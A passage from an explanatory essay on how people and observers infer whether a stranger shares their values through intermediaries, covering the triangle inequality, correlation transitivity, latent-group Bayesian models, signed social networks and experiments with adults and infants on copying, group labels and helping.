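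Even when participants in the gem experiment chose successfully, they may have been judging competence instead of values. Someone who earns more for yellow and sees an agent walk to purple might conclude that the agent wants something else, or that it is bad at the game. Either way, the participant would copy the agent that went for yellow. The same goes for the unfamiliar agents, since participants would choose the same path whether they inferred that Clara wants what Amir wants or that she is as good a player as he is. The counts therefore show whom people copied, but not which inference they made. An experiment could separate the two by including an agent that pursues the wrong gem with obvious skill and another that pursues the right one clumsily.

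The 2025 paper doesn't settle the matter, because it leaves out the question about agents known only through others, and its later experiments gave every unfamiliar agent a visible colour that could indicate its group. One of those experiments repeated the hidden-location task with familiar agents, using items that varied in shape and colour, and participants followed the aligned agent in 414 of 600 choices, or 69%. A new sample therefore also copied on direct evidence, though less strongly. The evidence from these experiments for the inference from Amir to Clara without a visible label comes from 78 people who made two choices each.

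### Disagreements on the same choices

Whether people should make the inference, which is a separate question from whether they do, depends a great deal on whether the diner and Amir were compared on the same choices as Amir and Clara.

Suppose they do. Over 100 menus, the diner and Amir would order differently from 10, and Amir and Clara from 10. Wherever the diner and Clara differ, Amir must differ from at least one of them, because if he matched both they would match each other. So the diner and Clara can differ on at most 20 menus. This is the triangle inequality, the rule that going from one point to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly:

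disagreement(diner, Clara) ≤ disagreement(diner, Amir) + disagreement(Amir, Clara).

The rule holds whatever the reasons for people's choices and however many dishes are on each menu. The diner and Clara may differ on far fewer than 20 menus. If each menu has only two dishes and both disagreements fall on the same 10 menus, the diner and Clara agree on everything. They differ on about 18 menus if the disagreements are independent.

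The guarantee weakens with every extra person in the chain. With five links, each allowing 10% disagreement, it ensures only 50% agreement, which is what choosing at random would achieve on menus of two dishes. It also counts all choices equally, so the 20 menus on which Clara differs from the diner may include every menu with a dish that makes the diner ill.

The observer also has least need for the guarantee where it is strongest. A diner who knows their own preferences on those 100 menus, and sees what Clara orders from each, can compare Clara with themselves without using Amir's choices. The triangle inequality helps only when the observer knows how much the other two agree but not the choices behind that agreement. For example, Amir might mention that he and Clara disagreed about 10 films on a list of 100 that the diner has also rated.

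### Correlated ratings

People who rate things on a scale can agree to a degree, usually measured by a correlation from −1 for exact opposition to 1 for perfect agreement. Treating correlations like the agreement rates above can lead to badly wrong conclusions.

Let a be the correlation between the diner's ratings and Amir's, b the correlation between Amir's and Clara's, and c the unknown correlation between the diner's and Clara's, all over the same dishes. The essay *When is correlation transitive* proves that

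ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) ≤ c ≤ ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

The proof rescales everyone's ratings to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then splits the diner's ratings into a part that follows Amir's, of size a, and a remainder unrelated to Amir's, of size √(1 − a²). Clara's ratings split in the same way, with b in place of a. The parts that follow Amir contribute ab to the correlation between the diner and Clara. The remainders can agree, be unrelated or be exactly opposed, and an observer can't tell which from Amir's ratings.

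When both known correlations equal a, the lower limit on the third simplifies to 2a² − 1. If both are 0.8, the third must be at least 0.28. If both are 0.7, it could be as low as −0.02, so the diner and Clara might have no taste in common. The third correlation must be positive once a exceeds about 0.71.

In a case exactly at that limit, Amir likes dishes that are hot and cheap, and weighs the two qualities equally, while the diner cares only about heat and Clara only about price. If hot and mild dishes cost the same on average, Amir's ratings correlate at 0.71 with the diner's, because both like heat, and at 0.71 with Clara's, because both like low prices. The diner's and Clara's ratings correlate at 0.

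*Quasi-triangle inequality for absolute correlation distance* (Dubrovskiy, 2022) shows that the ordinary triangle inequality fails when the distance between two sets of ratings is 1 minus the absolute value of their correlation. The distance from the diner to Clara can be as much as twice the sum of the two distances through Amir, but no more. If both links have a correlation of 0.8, their distances add up to 0.4, which would wrongly imply a correlation of at least 0.6 between the diner and Clara. The correct rule allows a distance of 0.8, so it guarantees an absolute correlation of only 0.2, slightly below the exact limit of 0.28. This measure also puts a person with exactly opposite tastes at distance zero, so it can't be used by itself to decide whom to copy.

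These are worst cases. *When is correlation transitive* also proves that if the three sets of ratings point in random directions, subject to the two known correlations, the expected value of the third correlation is the product ab. Two links of 0.7 then give the diner an expected correlation of 0.49, and two of 0.3 give 0.09. In the joke ratings that Analytis and colleagues studied, two people's ratings correlated at 0.11 on average, so a link through a typical third person would have an expected correlation of about 0.01. Agreement through a third person is still better than no evidence, but for matters of taste the advantage can be too small to notice.

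The product of the two correlations is only a default estimate for someone who knows nothing else. If the diner's ratings and Amir's correlate at 0.5, and so do Amir's and Clara's, the diner should expect a correlation of 0.25 with Clara. If the diner later finds that it is 0.4, that suggests all three share some underlying taste. An observer who already has reason to believe in such shared tastes can trust agreement through a third person more than the product alone would justify.

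### Different choices and types of people

Clara's case in the restaurant was harder than any of these because the comparisons covered different choices. The diner had compared their own tastes with Amir's on curry and lamb, but could compare Clara's with Amir's only on dishes the diner knew nothing about. Even perfect agreement in both comparisons would not guarantee that Clara shared the diner's tastes. Amir could agree with the diner on every main course and with Clara on every dessert, while Clara hated every main course the diner loved. As Taylor-Davies and colleagues note in their 2025 paper, sharing someone's favourite kind of film doesn't tell you whether you will enjoy the restaurant they choose.

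To infer one set of choices from the other, the observer needs an assumption about how people's tastes are related. The simplest is that people come in types, and that people of the same type have the same preferences about everything relevant. The 2025 paper supports this kind of assumption on the grounds that evolution and culture partly shape everyone's values, so one person's preferences carry some information about another's.

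Suppose there are two equally common types, the diner is 90% sure that Amir is of their own type, and independent evidence makes it 90% likely that Clara is of Amir's type. Clara can be of the diner's type in two ways. Either both links hold, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, or both fail, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. In the second case Amir is of the other type and Clara differs from Amir, which brings her back to the diner's type. The total is 0.82. If Clara in turn has a 90% chance of being of the same type as a fourth person, Dev, then the probability that Dev is of the diner's type is

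0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756.

Each further link moves the probability closer to 0.5, its value if the diner knew nothing. Whether that is high enough depends on the copying threshold. For the menu of four dishes, a chain of any length is enough, because copying is worthwhile above 3/8 and even a stranger has a probability of 0.5 when the two types are equally common. For a menu that could make the diner ill, the threshold is 3/4. Dev just passes it, but someone linked to Dev in the same way would have a probability of about 0.70 and fall short.

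A 90% link between Amir and Clara takes more than one matching order. When they order the same unfamiliar dish, either may have slipped and chosen the dish they like less, whereas only Amir can slip when the diner sees Amir choose curry over lamb, because the diner knows their own preference. If both order their favourite 90% of the time, and the menu has two dishes that divide the types, two people match 82% of the time if they are of the same type and 18% if they are not. One match therefore makes it 82% likely that Clara is of Amir's type. The probability that she is of the diner's type is 0.756, the same as for Dev, after allowing for the diner's remaining doubt about Amir. Two matches on separate menus would make the link between Amir and Clara about 95% likely.

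The diner also can't tell whether the types prefer different dishes on an unreadable menu. Amir and Clara may have ordered the same dish because everyone prefers it to the alternative. Suppose Amir is certainly of the diner's type, but there is an even chance that everyone prefers the same dish. One match then makes it only 62% likely that Clara is of the diner's type, compared with 82% if the types were known to prefer different dishes.

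Watching someone whose tastes are known to be different can solve this problem. If Bea, who is known to be of the other type, sees the same menu and orders the other dish, the two types probably do prefer different dishes on that menu. The probability for Clara then goes back up to 82%. Bea is not someone the diner can usefully copy, but her order makes Clara's agreement with Amir much more informative.

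Having several intermediaries also helps. If Clara's agreement with Amir gives a 0.82 chance that she is of the diner's type, and separate evidence through another friend also gives 0.82, the two together give 0.95, which is more than the 0.90 the diner got from watching Amir choose once. So enough indirect evidence can replace direct evidence, and even beat a small amount of it, as long as the assumption about types is right and the pieces of evidence are independent. They are not independent if both friends ordered what the waiter recommended, and if Clara was copying Amir, their match is not evidence of her values.

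In the gem experiment, the agents in the hidden-location task chose consistently, so an observer who believed there were only two types of agent would have needed very little evidence about each agent. Participants who doubted this would still have had good reason to follow an agent linked to the aligned one, as the next calculation shows. Doubt about the number of types should therefore not have been enough, alone, to make participants guess, though it should have lowered their confidence.

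### The enemy of my enemy

Agreement through a third person is hardly affected by the number of types. With k equally common types, and links with probabilities a and b, the chance that Clara is of the diner's type is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1).

If each link holds with probability 0.9, the probability that Clara shares the diner's type is 0.82 with two types and 0.811 with ten. It is slightly lower with ten because Clara is less likely to match the diner by chance when both links fail. Each link also takes more evidence to establish when there are more types. To be 90% sure that a stranger shares one's type, an observer needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1 if there are two types, and 81 to 1 if there are ten.

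How much the diner can learn from disagreement depends on the number of types. Suppose the diner knows that Bea's type differs from the diner's own, and that Clara's type differs from Bea's. If there are only two types, Clara must be of the diner's type. If there are ten equally common types, Clara could belong to any of the nine that are not Bea's, so the chance that she is aligned with the diner is 1 in 9, barely better than the 1 in 10 for a stranger.

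With k types, the chance is 1/(k − 1). The diner with the four-dish menu needs a chance above 3/8, so Bea's enemy is worth copying if there are three types, where the chance is 1/2, but not if there are four, where it is 1/3.

The relative sizes of the types matter as well as their number. Suppose there are still ten types, but the diner's type and one other each make up 45% of the population, and the other eight share the remaining 10%. Bea probably belongs to the other large type, so anyone who differs from her probably belongs to the diner's. The chance that Clara is aligned is then about 0.71. An observer who wants to use disagreement this way therefore has to learn how many types there are and how large they are.

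Two related inferences hold for any number of types. If Bea's type differs from the diner's and Clara shares Bea's type, then Clara's type also differs from the diner's. And if Amir shares the diner's type and Clara does not share Amir's, then Clara does not share the diner's. Disagreement is therefore more reliable for ruling people out than for finding someone to copy.

Social psychologists reached a similar distinction by studying friends and enemies. Structural balance theory, which Fritz Heider began in the 1940s, holds that groups of three tend to become either three friends or two friends with a common enemy. *Structural Balance*, a chapter in an online textbook on networks, explains the theorem of Cartwright and Harary (1956) that a balanced network splits into two opposed factions. In 1967 James Davis relaxed the theory to allow several factions. Three people can then all be enemies,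 since each may belong to a different faction, and the theory rules out only two enemies with a friend in common.

*Signed Networks in Social Media* (Leskovec, Huttenlocher and Kleinberg, 2010) tested these theories on three websites where users could mark one another positively or negatively. Users of the review site Epinions declared trust or distrust in other reviewers, users of the technology site Slashdot named friends and foes, and Wikipedia editors voted for or against candidates for administrator. The researchers counted every set of three people who were all linked, ignoring which person in each pair had marked the other.

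Their counts let us calculate how often two people had a positive link, given how each was linked to a third person. Over all links, the positive share was 85% on Epinions, 77% on Slashdot and 79% on Wikipedia. When both people had a positive link to the third, the share rose to 98%, 97% and 96%. When both had a negative link to the third, it was 78%, 69% and 87%. People with a common friend were therefore more likely than average to have a positive link on all three sites. People with a common enemy were more likely than average to have one only on Wikipedia, where the links were votes for or against a candidate, and less likely on the other two sites.

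This is the pattern one would expect if most populations have more than two types, but the data can't establish that they do, because a positive mark doesn't have to mean shared values. Leskovec and colleagues found that many of the marks are better explained as judgements of status. If one user marks a second positively, and the second marks a third positively, any link from the third back to the first is negative far more often than chance would predict, which is consistent with the third seeing the first as lower in status. An observer who treated the marks as signs of shared tastes would expect that link to be positive.

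The comparison with chance is also contested. Leskovec and colleagues shuffled the positive and negative signs at random among the existing links, which ignores that some people receive or give far more negative marks than others. One widely disliked user can create many sets of three mutual enemies without there being three factions. Hao and Kovács built networks that were strongly balanced by design and found that existing methods of comparison could fail to detect that balance (*Proper network randomization is key to assessing social balance*, 2024). They argue that a fair test must preserve both who is linked to whom and each person's tendency towards positive or negative links.

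## When do groups and group labels show who shares your values?

To judge Clara through Amir or Bea, the diner had to know how many types of people there were and how common each type was. Diners in a restaurant aren't told this, but one who watches enough orders may notice that some people keep making similar choices, and may start to treat them as a latent group, an unlabelled set of people with similar preferences. Sometimes a group cue, such as a colour or an accent, may also indicate who belongs to which group. Both latent groups and group cues can serve as indirect evidence of a person's values.

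### Inferring groups without knowing how many there are

Gershman and Cikara, in *Social Structure Learning*, review a method that treats the number of groups as one more thing to infer. The observer considers every way of dividing the agents into groups, counting itself as one of them, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(grouping | choices) is proportional to P(choices | grouping) × P(grouping).

The first term on the right is high when people in the same group chose alike. That term alone would favour many tiny groups, since nobody disagrees in a group of one. The prior, P(grouping), corrects for this by favouring a few large groups. It comes from the Chinese restaurant process, a model in which customers enter a restaurant one at a time and sit at any of an endless number of tables, each of which stands for a group. When n people are already seated, the next customer joins a table of m people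 with probability m/(n + α) and starts a new table with probability α/(n + α), where α is called the concentration parameter. With α at 1, a hundred people form about five groups on average, and with α at 4 they form between 13 and 14.

In an example with three agents, the diner, Amir and Clara, α is 1 and the diner starts the first group. Amir joins the diner with probability 1/2. If Amir joins, Clara joins them with probability 2/3, so the prior probability that all three form one group is 1/3. Each of the other four possible groupings has a prior probability of 1/6.

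Now suppose the diner and Amir have ordered from the same three menus, and Amir and Clara from three others. Each menu has two dishes. As before, people order their favourite 90% of the time, so two people in the same group match 82% of the time. Two people in unrelated groups match 50% of the time. If a grouping puts a pair together, each match between them multiplies the grouping's weight by 0.82/0.5, or 1.64, and each mismatch multiplies it by 0.18/0.5, or 0.36.

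| Grouping | Before any orders | Amir matches the diner 3 times, Clara matches Amir 3 times | Amir matches the diner 3 times, Clara never matches Amir |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| Diner and Amir together, Clara apart | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Amir and Clara together, diner apart | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Diner and Clara together, Amir apart | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
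| All apart | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| **Diner and Clara share a group** | **0.50** | **0.80** | **0.21** |

The diner has never compared tastes with Clara, but the probability that the two of them share a group rises from 0.50 to 0.80 when she agrees with Amir and falls to 0.21 when she doesn't. It doesn't fall further mainly because Amir may have matched the diner by chance.

The answer depends on α. With α at 4, the diner initially expects many groups, and the same six matches raise the probability for Clara only from 0.20 to 0.46. That still exceeds the 3/8 threshold for copying from the four-dish menu, while a stranger's probability of 0.20 does not.

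An observer can also learn α from experience, which Gershman and Cikara use to explain a change in infancy. In one well-known experiment, 14-month-olds who liked crackers acted as though an adult did too, even after watching the adult prefer broccoli, while 18-month-olds understood that the adult's taste could differ. Later work found that 14-month-olds could learn to tell preferences apart after meeting several adults with different tastes. On Gershman and Cikara's account, infants start with a strong expectation that everyone belongs to one group, and meeting adults with different tastes weakens it. That expectation would already have weakened in the two- and three-year-olds who did not assume shared tastes in Doan, Friedman and Denison's study.

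### Does a third person change whom people side with?

A third person's opinions can strongly affect how people judge a demonstrator if they infer groups, but should make no difference if they consider only how often they and the demonstrator have agreed. Gershman and Cikara cite a 2017 paper by Gershman, Pouncy and Gweon for the details of their model. That paper first confirmed that people tend to follow those whose past choices resemble their own. Its other four experiments held the overlap in choices equal and varied which groups the choices implied, and the results favoured the group model.

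Lau's *Reframing Social Categorisation as Latent Structure Learning for Understanding Political Behaviour* describes a 2018 study in which Lau and colleagues applied the same idea to politics. Participants answered yes or no to a question such as whether genetically modified food should carry a label. They then guessed how three strangers, A, B and C, had answered, and learned whether they were right. After a series of issues, they had to side with A or B on a new issue without knowing what it was or what either had said. A and B had agreed with the participant equally often, but C had agreed more with B than with A.

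Participants were more likely to side with B when C also agreed with them on most issues, which made the participant, B and C look like a group. When C mostly disagreed with the participant, B and C looked like a group that left the participant out, and participants leaned towards A.

Participants also rated a person as more competent, moral and likeable when the choices placed that person in the participants' own group. An observer who rates people this way confuses shared values with competence.

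In a final experiment, Lau and colleagues put each participant on a coloured team. A always wore the participant's colour and B wore the other one. Participants who inferred that they belonged with B chose B about half the time, so team colour and inferred group had roughly equal and opposite effects. When both favoured A, participants chose A even more often than in the experiments without teams.

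Lau, Gershman and Cikara (2020), in *Social structure learning in human anterior insula*, repeated the task with 42 people in a brain scanner. Each met six sets of three strangers, A, B and C, and went through eight issues with each set. A and B always took opposite sides, and C agreed with B on five issues and with A on three. In a logistic regression that controlled for B's own agreement with the participant, agreement between C and the participant raised the odds of choosing B (b = 1.322 in log odds, p = 0.008).

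That coefficient, 1.322, is easy to misread because the model also contains an interaction of −0.307 between B's agreement and C's. If the model counts agreement in issues from 0 to 8, which fits the reported standard errors, 1.322 is the effect of agreeing with C on one more issue when B has never agreed with the participant. In that case C's agreement could not vary, because a stranger who matched B on five issues would agree with the participant on exactly the other three.

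When A and B have each agreed with the participant four times, the effect of each issue C agrees on is 1.322 − 4 × 0.307, or about 0.09. Moving C from one agreement to seven would raise the chance of choosing B from roughly 43% to 57%. The effect is modest, and the coefficients alone don't show how precise the estimate is.

In a larger test before the scans, 333 people did a version of the task in which A and B each agreed with them on exactly four issues, and C agreed on either one or seven. C's level of agreement had no detectable effect on their choices (b = 0.023, 95% confidence interval −0.161 to 0.207). Even the top of that interval would shift choices by only about five percentage points. Lau and colleagues reply that the effect is small, that these participants were new to the task and had little time, and that C did matter on the last of the six choices (p = 0.046). But one choice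 in six, picked out afterwards, can easily reach that level by chance. The evidence that people use a third person's agreement is therefore mixed, much as it was in the gem experiment.

When C affects participants' choices, their similarity to each individual stranger can't fully explain those choices. Participants may be inferring groups, but reasoning along a chain from C to B would lead to the same choices. Participants in the scanner also couldn't do well or badly by siding with B. The researchers assigned positions at random, apart from the fixed pattern of agreement among the strangers, so these experiments test how people choose allies but not whether their choices turn out well.

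### What the brain scans add

Lau and colleagues used the scans to look for brain activity that tracked inferred groups separately from similarity. For every guess a participant made about a stranger, one model calculated how often the two had agreed so far, and another calculated the probability that they shared a latent group. Activity in the right anterior insula, a region folded into the side of the brain, tracked the group model, while activity in the pregenual anterior cingulate, near the front, tracked similarity.

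Adding the insula signal, recorded as participants looked at A and B before choosing, also improved the group model's predictions of whom they would side with (p = 0.021). Adding the cingulate signal to the similarity model did not improve its predictions.

However, the two models' outputs had an average correlation of 0.86, so it is hard to tell which one better explains activity in a brain region. When the researchers analysed both together with a third model, based on whether two people agreed with the same others, no region passed the statistical threshold. A separate comparison favoured the group model in the insula but was inconclusive in the cingulate. The scans give some reason to think that people keep track of something like group membership while they learn about others. They don't make up for the weak behavioural effect, and they can't show that tracking groups helps anyone choose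 whom to copy.

### Learning what a label means

A visible label can help an observer with complete strangers, provided the observer has learned what the label means. Taylor-Davies and colleagues formalise this in their 2025 paper by assuming that each latent group influences both its members' preferences and their group cues. By watching some members choose, the observer learns what people with a given cue tend to want, and then applies this to new people:

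P(aligned | cue) = sum over groups of P(aligned | group) × P(group | cue).

Suppose 90% of people in red scarves belong to a group in which 80% share the diner's taste, and the other 10% belong to a group in which 30% do. A stranger in a red scarf shares the diner's taste with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. If half the members of each group share the diner's taste, the probability is 0.5 whatever the stranger is wearing. The diner's own scarf doesn't appear in the formula, whereas someone with a plain ingroup bias copies whoever wears the same scarf as they do.

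The paper's second experiment separated these two strategies. Its 150 participants moved around a grid collecting items that varied in colour and shape, but only one of those features affected each participant's points. After learning their own preferences, participants watched four agents choose items. Two agents had reddish avatars and two had bluish ones, marking groups that favoured different item colours or different shapes. Nobody told the participants that there were groups. Then two new agents, one from each group, each went to a mystery box, and the participant had to pick a box too.

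| Did the groups differ on the feature that earned the participant points? | Participant's own avatar | Choices following one group |
|---|---|---|
| No | Grey | 63 of 120 (53%) |
| No | Colour of either group, at random | 57 of 120 (48%) |
| Yes | Grey | 98 of 124 (79%) |
| Yes | Colour of the aligned group | 91 of 116 (78%) |
| Yes | Colour of the misaligned group | 83 of 120 (69%) |

In the last three rows, the counts are for the aligned group. When the groups differed on something that didn't affect participants' points, participants chose almost evenly between them, even if they wore one of the group colours. When the difference did affect their points, they favoured the aligned group, even when their own avatar had the other group's colour. Ingroup bias alone would predict only the result in the fourth row.

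The paper's significance tests treat every choice as independent, but each condition had 30 people who made about four choices each. If each person's choices amounted to a single decision, the result for the misleading colour would be borderline, while the results in the two rows above it would still be well beyond chance.

A participant could have produced all of these results with a simpler rule of copying the group they had agreed with most often. The third experiment, with 60 people, tested whether participants were using that rule. One group liked yellow items and circles, and the other liked green items and triangles. Each participant liked either yellow and triangles or green and circles, and so shared a colour preference with one group and a shape preference with the other. The agents they watched made three choices between colours and two between shapes, so someone who only counted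 agreements would always copy the group with the matching colour preference.

Before each mystery choice, participants learned whether the boxes differed in colour or in shape, and they usually switched groups to follow the one that shared their preference for that feature. Participants with grey avatars did this in 63 of 87 colour choices and 60 of 87 shape choices. The others had avatars in the colour of the group that shared their shape preference. They followed the appropriate group in 68 of 90 shape choices and 55 of 90 colour choices. The rate was lowest for these colour choices, the only ones where participants had to go against their own label.

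The experiment doesn't rule out that participants may have kept two tallies of agreement, one for colour and one for shape. Taylor-Davies and colleagues acknowledge this, but they regard keeping such tallies as already associating groups with preferences, which is the core of their model. The difference hardly matters to an observer choosing whom to copy until a choice involves a new combination of features.

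These participants did not belong wholly to either group, so an observer who asked only "is this person in my group?" would have had no good answer. Asking "does this person's group want what I want from this choice?" gave the right answer each time. Gershman and Cikara make a related point in their review about people who group their friends one way by musical taste and another way by politics. The restaurant process puts each person at a single table, so it needs an extension to handle groups that cut across one another.

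The paper's first experiment appears to reuse data from the 2023 gem study rather than independently replicate it, because its total of 126 out of 144 choices exactly matches the earlier counts. The second and third experiments used new participants.

### Copying one's own group anyway

In other experiments, people copied their own group even when membership was arbitrary. For *Copy the In-group* (2022), Montrey and Shultz randomly assigned 540 adults to colour-coded groups and had them guess which of two nests a rabbit would choose. Sanchez (2022) describes the first experiment in *Even completely arbitrary group membership has a surprisingly strong influence*. Participants picked three earlier players to observe, and could also consult a machine that was right two-thirds of the time. When they agreed with someone they had observed, that person was from their own group 62% of the time.

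Most participants did not rate their own group as more reliable. In a second experiment, people who considered their own group less competent still preferred to copy it. This bias was strongest when information was scarce. When participants observed one person, 71% of agreements were with their own group, compared with 56% when they observed four.

This bias comes partly from whom people choose to observe. In the first experiment, 61% of the players participants chose to observe were from their own group. If both figures are simple shares, someone who treated all the observed players alike would have ended up close to the same 62%. The paper describes this preference for observing one's own group as strengthening the copying bias, not as the whole explanation. The preference could not have affected the mystery-box experiments, because participants saw both agents.

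Taylor-Davies and colleagues reconcile the findings by treating ingroup bias as a low-effort approximation. People in the same real-world group often do want similar things, so copying one's own group usually works well enough, and people may abandon it only when they have evidence that it fails. They suggest a model that adds an ingroup bias to the inference about preferences. The bias would count for more when the groups are well established and the evidence is poor. This model would also allow for children who prefer to learn from teachers over other children, since they have reason to think teachers know more.

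The rabbit game fits this account fairly well. It gave participants no evidence that either group was better to copy, and both groups had the same payoffs, so favouring their own group didn't lower their payoff. But favouring their own colour also carried no penalty in the mystery-box condition where the groups differed on an irrelevant feature, and there the choices split 57 to 63. To explain that split, the combined model has to assume that watching four agents choose removed the bias completely. Another possible explanation is that participants in the rabbit game knew they belonged to a group and rated both groups before playing, whereas nobody told the mystery-box participants that their avatar's colour meant anything.

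The avatar's colour may still have had a small effect. In the second experiment, participants followed the aligned group 78% of the time with a matching avatar and 69% with a misleading one. In the third, across both kinds of choice, participants with a coloured avatar chose the group of that colour 57% of the time, while those with a grey avatar chose the same group 48% of the time. Each gap is about nine percentage points and could arise by chance about one time in ten. The combined model is untested, and the experiments used only a few groups, all new and artificial. People may find a person's accent or religion much harder to set aside than an avatar's colour.

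A bias toward copying one's own group might benefit a population even if it does little for an individual. In simulations of 400 individuals, Montrey and Shultz (2022, *Ingroup-Biased Copying Promotes Cultural Diversity and Complexity*) found that copying within groups let each group develop its own techniques, which others could later combine. When copying was very unreliable, the same bias could cause the population to lose techniques. In this model, more complex techniques are better for everyone, so the simulations don't address whether members of a group share values.

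### When one group becomes two

An observer who has learned what a group wants will eventually meet a member who wants something else. The observer can then revise its view of the whole group, place the person in a subgroup, or treat the person as an exception who doesn't belong. Martinez, Krasner and colleagues studied how much disagreement it takes to produce each response in *Social Group Discovery, Structure, and Stereotype Updating*.

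In the first experiment, 284 people learned the positions of eight strangers on eight political issues. Seven of the strangers nearly always agreed with one another. The eighth disagreed with the majority on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the issues, depending on the condition. Participants then rated how similar each pair of strangers was, and a clustering model estimated the number of groups from these ratings. The average estimate was 1.61 groups at 0% disagreement and rose with each level of disagreement, to 1.66, 1.87, 2.12 and 2.40. The researchers conclude that participants placed the dissenter in a subgroup at 25% disagreement and began to separate the dissenter from the group at about 50%. Three variants of the experiment, one with 560 people, gave similar results.

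On yes-or-no questions, an unrelated person would disagree with the majority half the time, so participants seem to have kept a dissenter in the group roughly as long as the dissenter agreed with it more often than chance. The exact threshold is less certain, because the clustering model often found more than one group even when nobody dissented. The similarity ratings are easier to interpret. In the 560-person experiment, participants rated the 25% dissenter's similarity to the others at 62 out of 100, and the others' similarity to one another at 74.

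Calling all the strangers Democrats or Republicans did not keep them in a single group. The estimate was already 1.85 at 25% disagreement and rose to 2.14 at 50%. A shared party label does not seem to stop people from noticing that someone votes differently.

An observer deciding whom to copy has to judge how much one member's dissent should affect trust in the next member. The model predicts that moderate dissent should lower confidence about a new member's opinion, and that extreme dissent should lower it less, because people will have stopped counting the dissenter as part of the group. Martinez and colleagues found this pattern in the confidence ratings in only two of their seven experiments. Participants' ratings of how similar the remaining members were to one another, an exploratory measure, fitted the prediction in most of the experiments. People seem to change whom they count as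 part of a group when someone's choices no longer fit, but it is much less clear that they adjust their trust in the other members as the model predicts.

Group membership also doesn't show how the groups treat one another, because two sets of people can divide into the same groups and still differ in the relations between them. *Inferring the internal structure of groups through the integration of statistical learning* extends group inference to subgroups, roles and the relations between them.

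## What do help, harm and enmity between agents reveal?

Two people can be rivals or look after each other whether or not they make the same choices. So far the diner has watched whether Clara orders what Amir orders. But Clara might also bring Amir a plate of curry, or take his plate away. Either act would show something about how she regards Amir, but not what she likes to eat. The diner has to work out whether Clara's regard for Amir has any bearing on her own tastes.

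### Helping as wanting what someone else wants

Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, treat a helper as an agent whose reward includes someone else's reward. In their model, if Clara is in a position to affect Amir,

Clara's reward = ρ × (Amir's expected reward) − (cost of Clara's action).

The number ρ sets how much Amir's reward matters to Clara compared with her own trouble. If ρ is positive, she helps him when the trouble is small enough, and if it is negative, she hinders him. *Reasoning about social choices and social relationships* (Jern and Kemp, 2014) similarly describes friends, strangers and enemies as people who give different weights to one another's rewards.

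An observer can infer ρ as it would any other part of a reward function, by asking how probable the act would be under each possible value. Suppose that if Clara passes Amir the curry, he gains 4 points and she loses 1, and that ρ is equally likely to be 1, 0 or −1. Compared with doing nothing, passing the curry is then worth 3, −1 or −5 to her. If she chooses noisily with β at 1, she passes it with probability 0.95, 0.27 or 0.01. Seeing her do so raises the probability that ρ is 1 from 0.33 to 0.78. If she lost 3 points by passing it, the probability would rise to 0.94, because someone indifferent to Amir would rarely give up that much.

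The calculation assumes that the observer knows what Amir wants. If he wanted the lamb, handing him the curry might be a way of keeping him from it. The model therefore infers both agents' goals together, using what the recipient was trying to do and how the other agent responded.

Ullman and colleagues showed 20 adults videos of a small agent and a large one in a maze that contained a flower and a tree. The large agent could push the small one around and, in half of the 24 scenarios, could also move a boulder. Participants judged whether the large agent wanted the flower, wanted the tree, or was helping or hindering the small agent. Their model's predictions correlated at 0.83 with the participants' answers, compared with 0.77 for a model that used only visual cues, such as the distance between the agents.

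The gap was much wider for telling helping from hindering, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.44. A push towards the flower helps the small agent only if that agent wants the flower, so movement alone doesn't show whether the push is help. The visual model also transferred badly to new situations. After it was trained on scenarios in which no boulder moved, its correlation with people's answers in the other scenarios was only 0.42.

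People's judgments sometimes differed from the goal-based model's. In one scenario, the large agent pushed the small one a single step towards the flower and then went to the tree. Participants took the push as strong evidence of helping, but it was not strong evidence under the model because the small agent was about to reach the flower anyway. People may therefore give credit for help that makes almost no difference.

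The formula doesn't include Clara's own liking for curry. As with the carnivore who orders for a vegan guest, her help shows only which dish she thinks will please Amir. That is useful to the diner if Amir shares the diner's tastes.

Powell proposes in *Adopted Utility Calculus* (2022) that infants first understand affiliation as the extent to which one person consistently takes on another's goals and needs. The proposal is meant to explain how infants reason about imitation, similarity, helpfulness and social groups without assuming that they are born with a moral sense or a general preference for people like themselves. It also suggests how help and agreement might be connected, since someone who has taken on a friend's goals will often act as the friend would. But they would be doing so for the friend's sake, and the resemblance could disappear when the friend isn't involved.

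### What infants make of agreement and help

Babies seem to connect agreement with friendliness before they can talk. In *Friends or Foes*, Liberman, Kinzler and Woodward (2014) showed 64 nine-month-olds videos of two adults tasting food. For a quarter of the infants, the adults liked and disliked the same foods, and for another quarter they had opposite reactions. The infants then saw the adults greet each other warmly in some clips and turn away from each other in others. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect.

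After the adults had agreed, infants looked longer at the unfriendly clips (an average of 9.7 seconds, against 7.8 for the friendly ones), and 12 of 16 infants showed this pattern. After the adults had disagreed, infants looked longer at the friendly clips (10.4 seconds against 6.7), and 15 of 16 showed this pattern. The remaining infants saw adults make the same sounds of pleasure and disgust while each ate from a separate bowl. These infants showed no reliable pattern, so the effect seems to depend on agreement about the same food. The experiment did not test whether infants reason in the opposite direction, from friendliness to shared tastes, as the diner has to.

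An observer can also misjudge how far a helper's goodwill extends. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (Pepe, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, each with 52 infants aged 14 to 15 months. In the first, one character helped another push a boulder up a hill, and a third character pushed them back down. Later, the helper and the hinderer took turns moving a wall out of the way of the character who had been helped. Infants looked longer when the hinderer moved the wall (20.9 seconds) than when the helper did (17.2 seconds), as if they had expected only the helper to help. When the character in need was a new one, they looked about equally long (19.4 and 19.6 seconds).

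This suggests that infants took the help as a sign of a tie between two characters, rather than of general kindness. The third experiment gave a less clear result. The helper chose between its old partner and a newcomer, and infants showed no sign of expecting it to favour the old partner. Pepe and colleagues suggest that infants may have found either choice informative, since the helper might have cared even more about the newcomer. To test this, in the fourth experiment a helper favoured recipient B over A, then C over B, and finally had to choose between A and C. The researchers conclude that infants infer how much a helper cares about each recipient. Other studies have found that infants also expect helpers to be kind to new recipients, so it remains unclear whether infants infer ties, traits or both.

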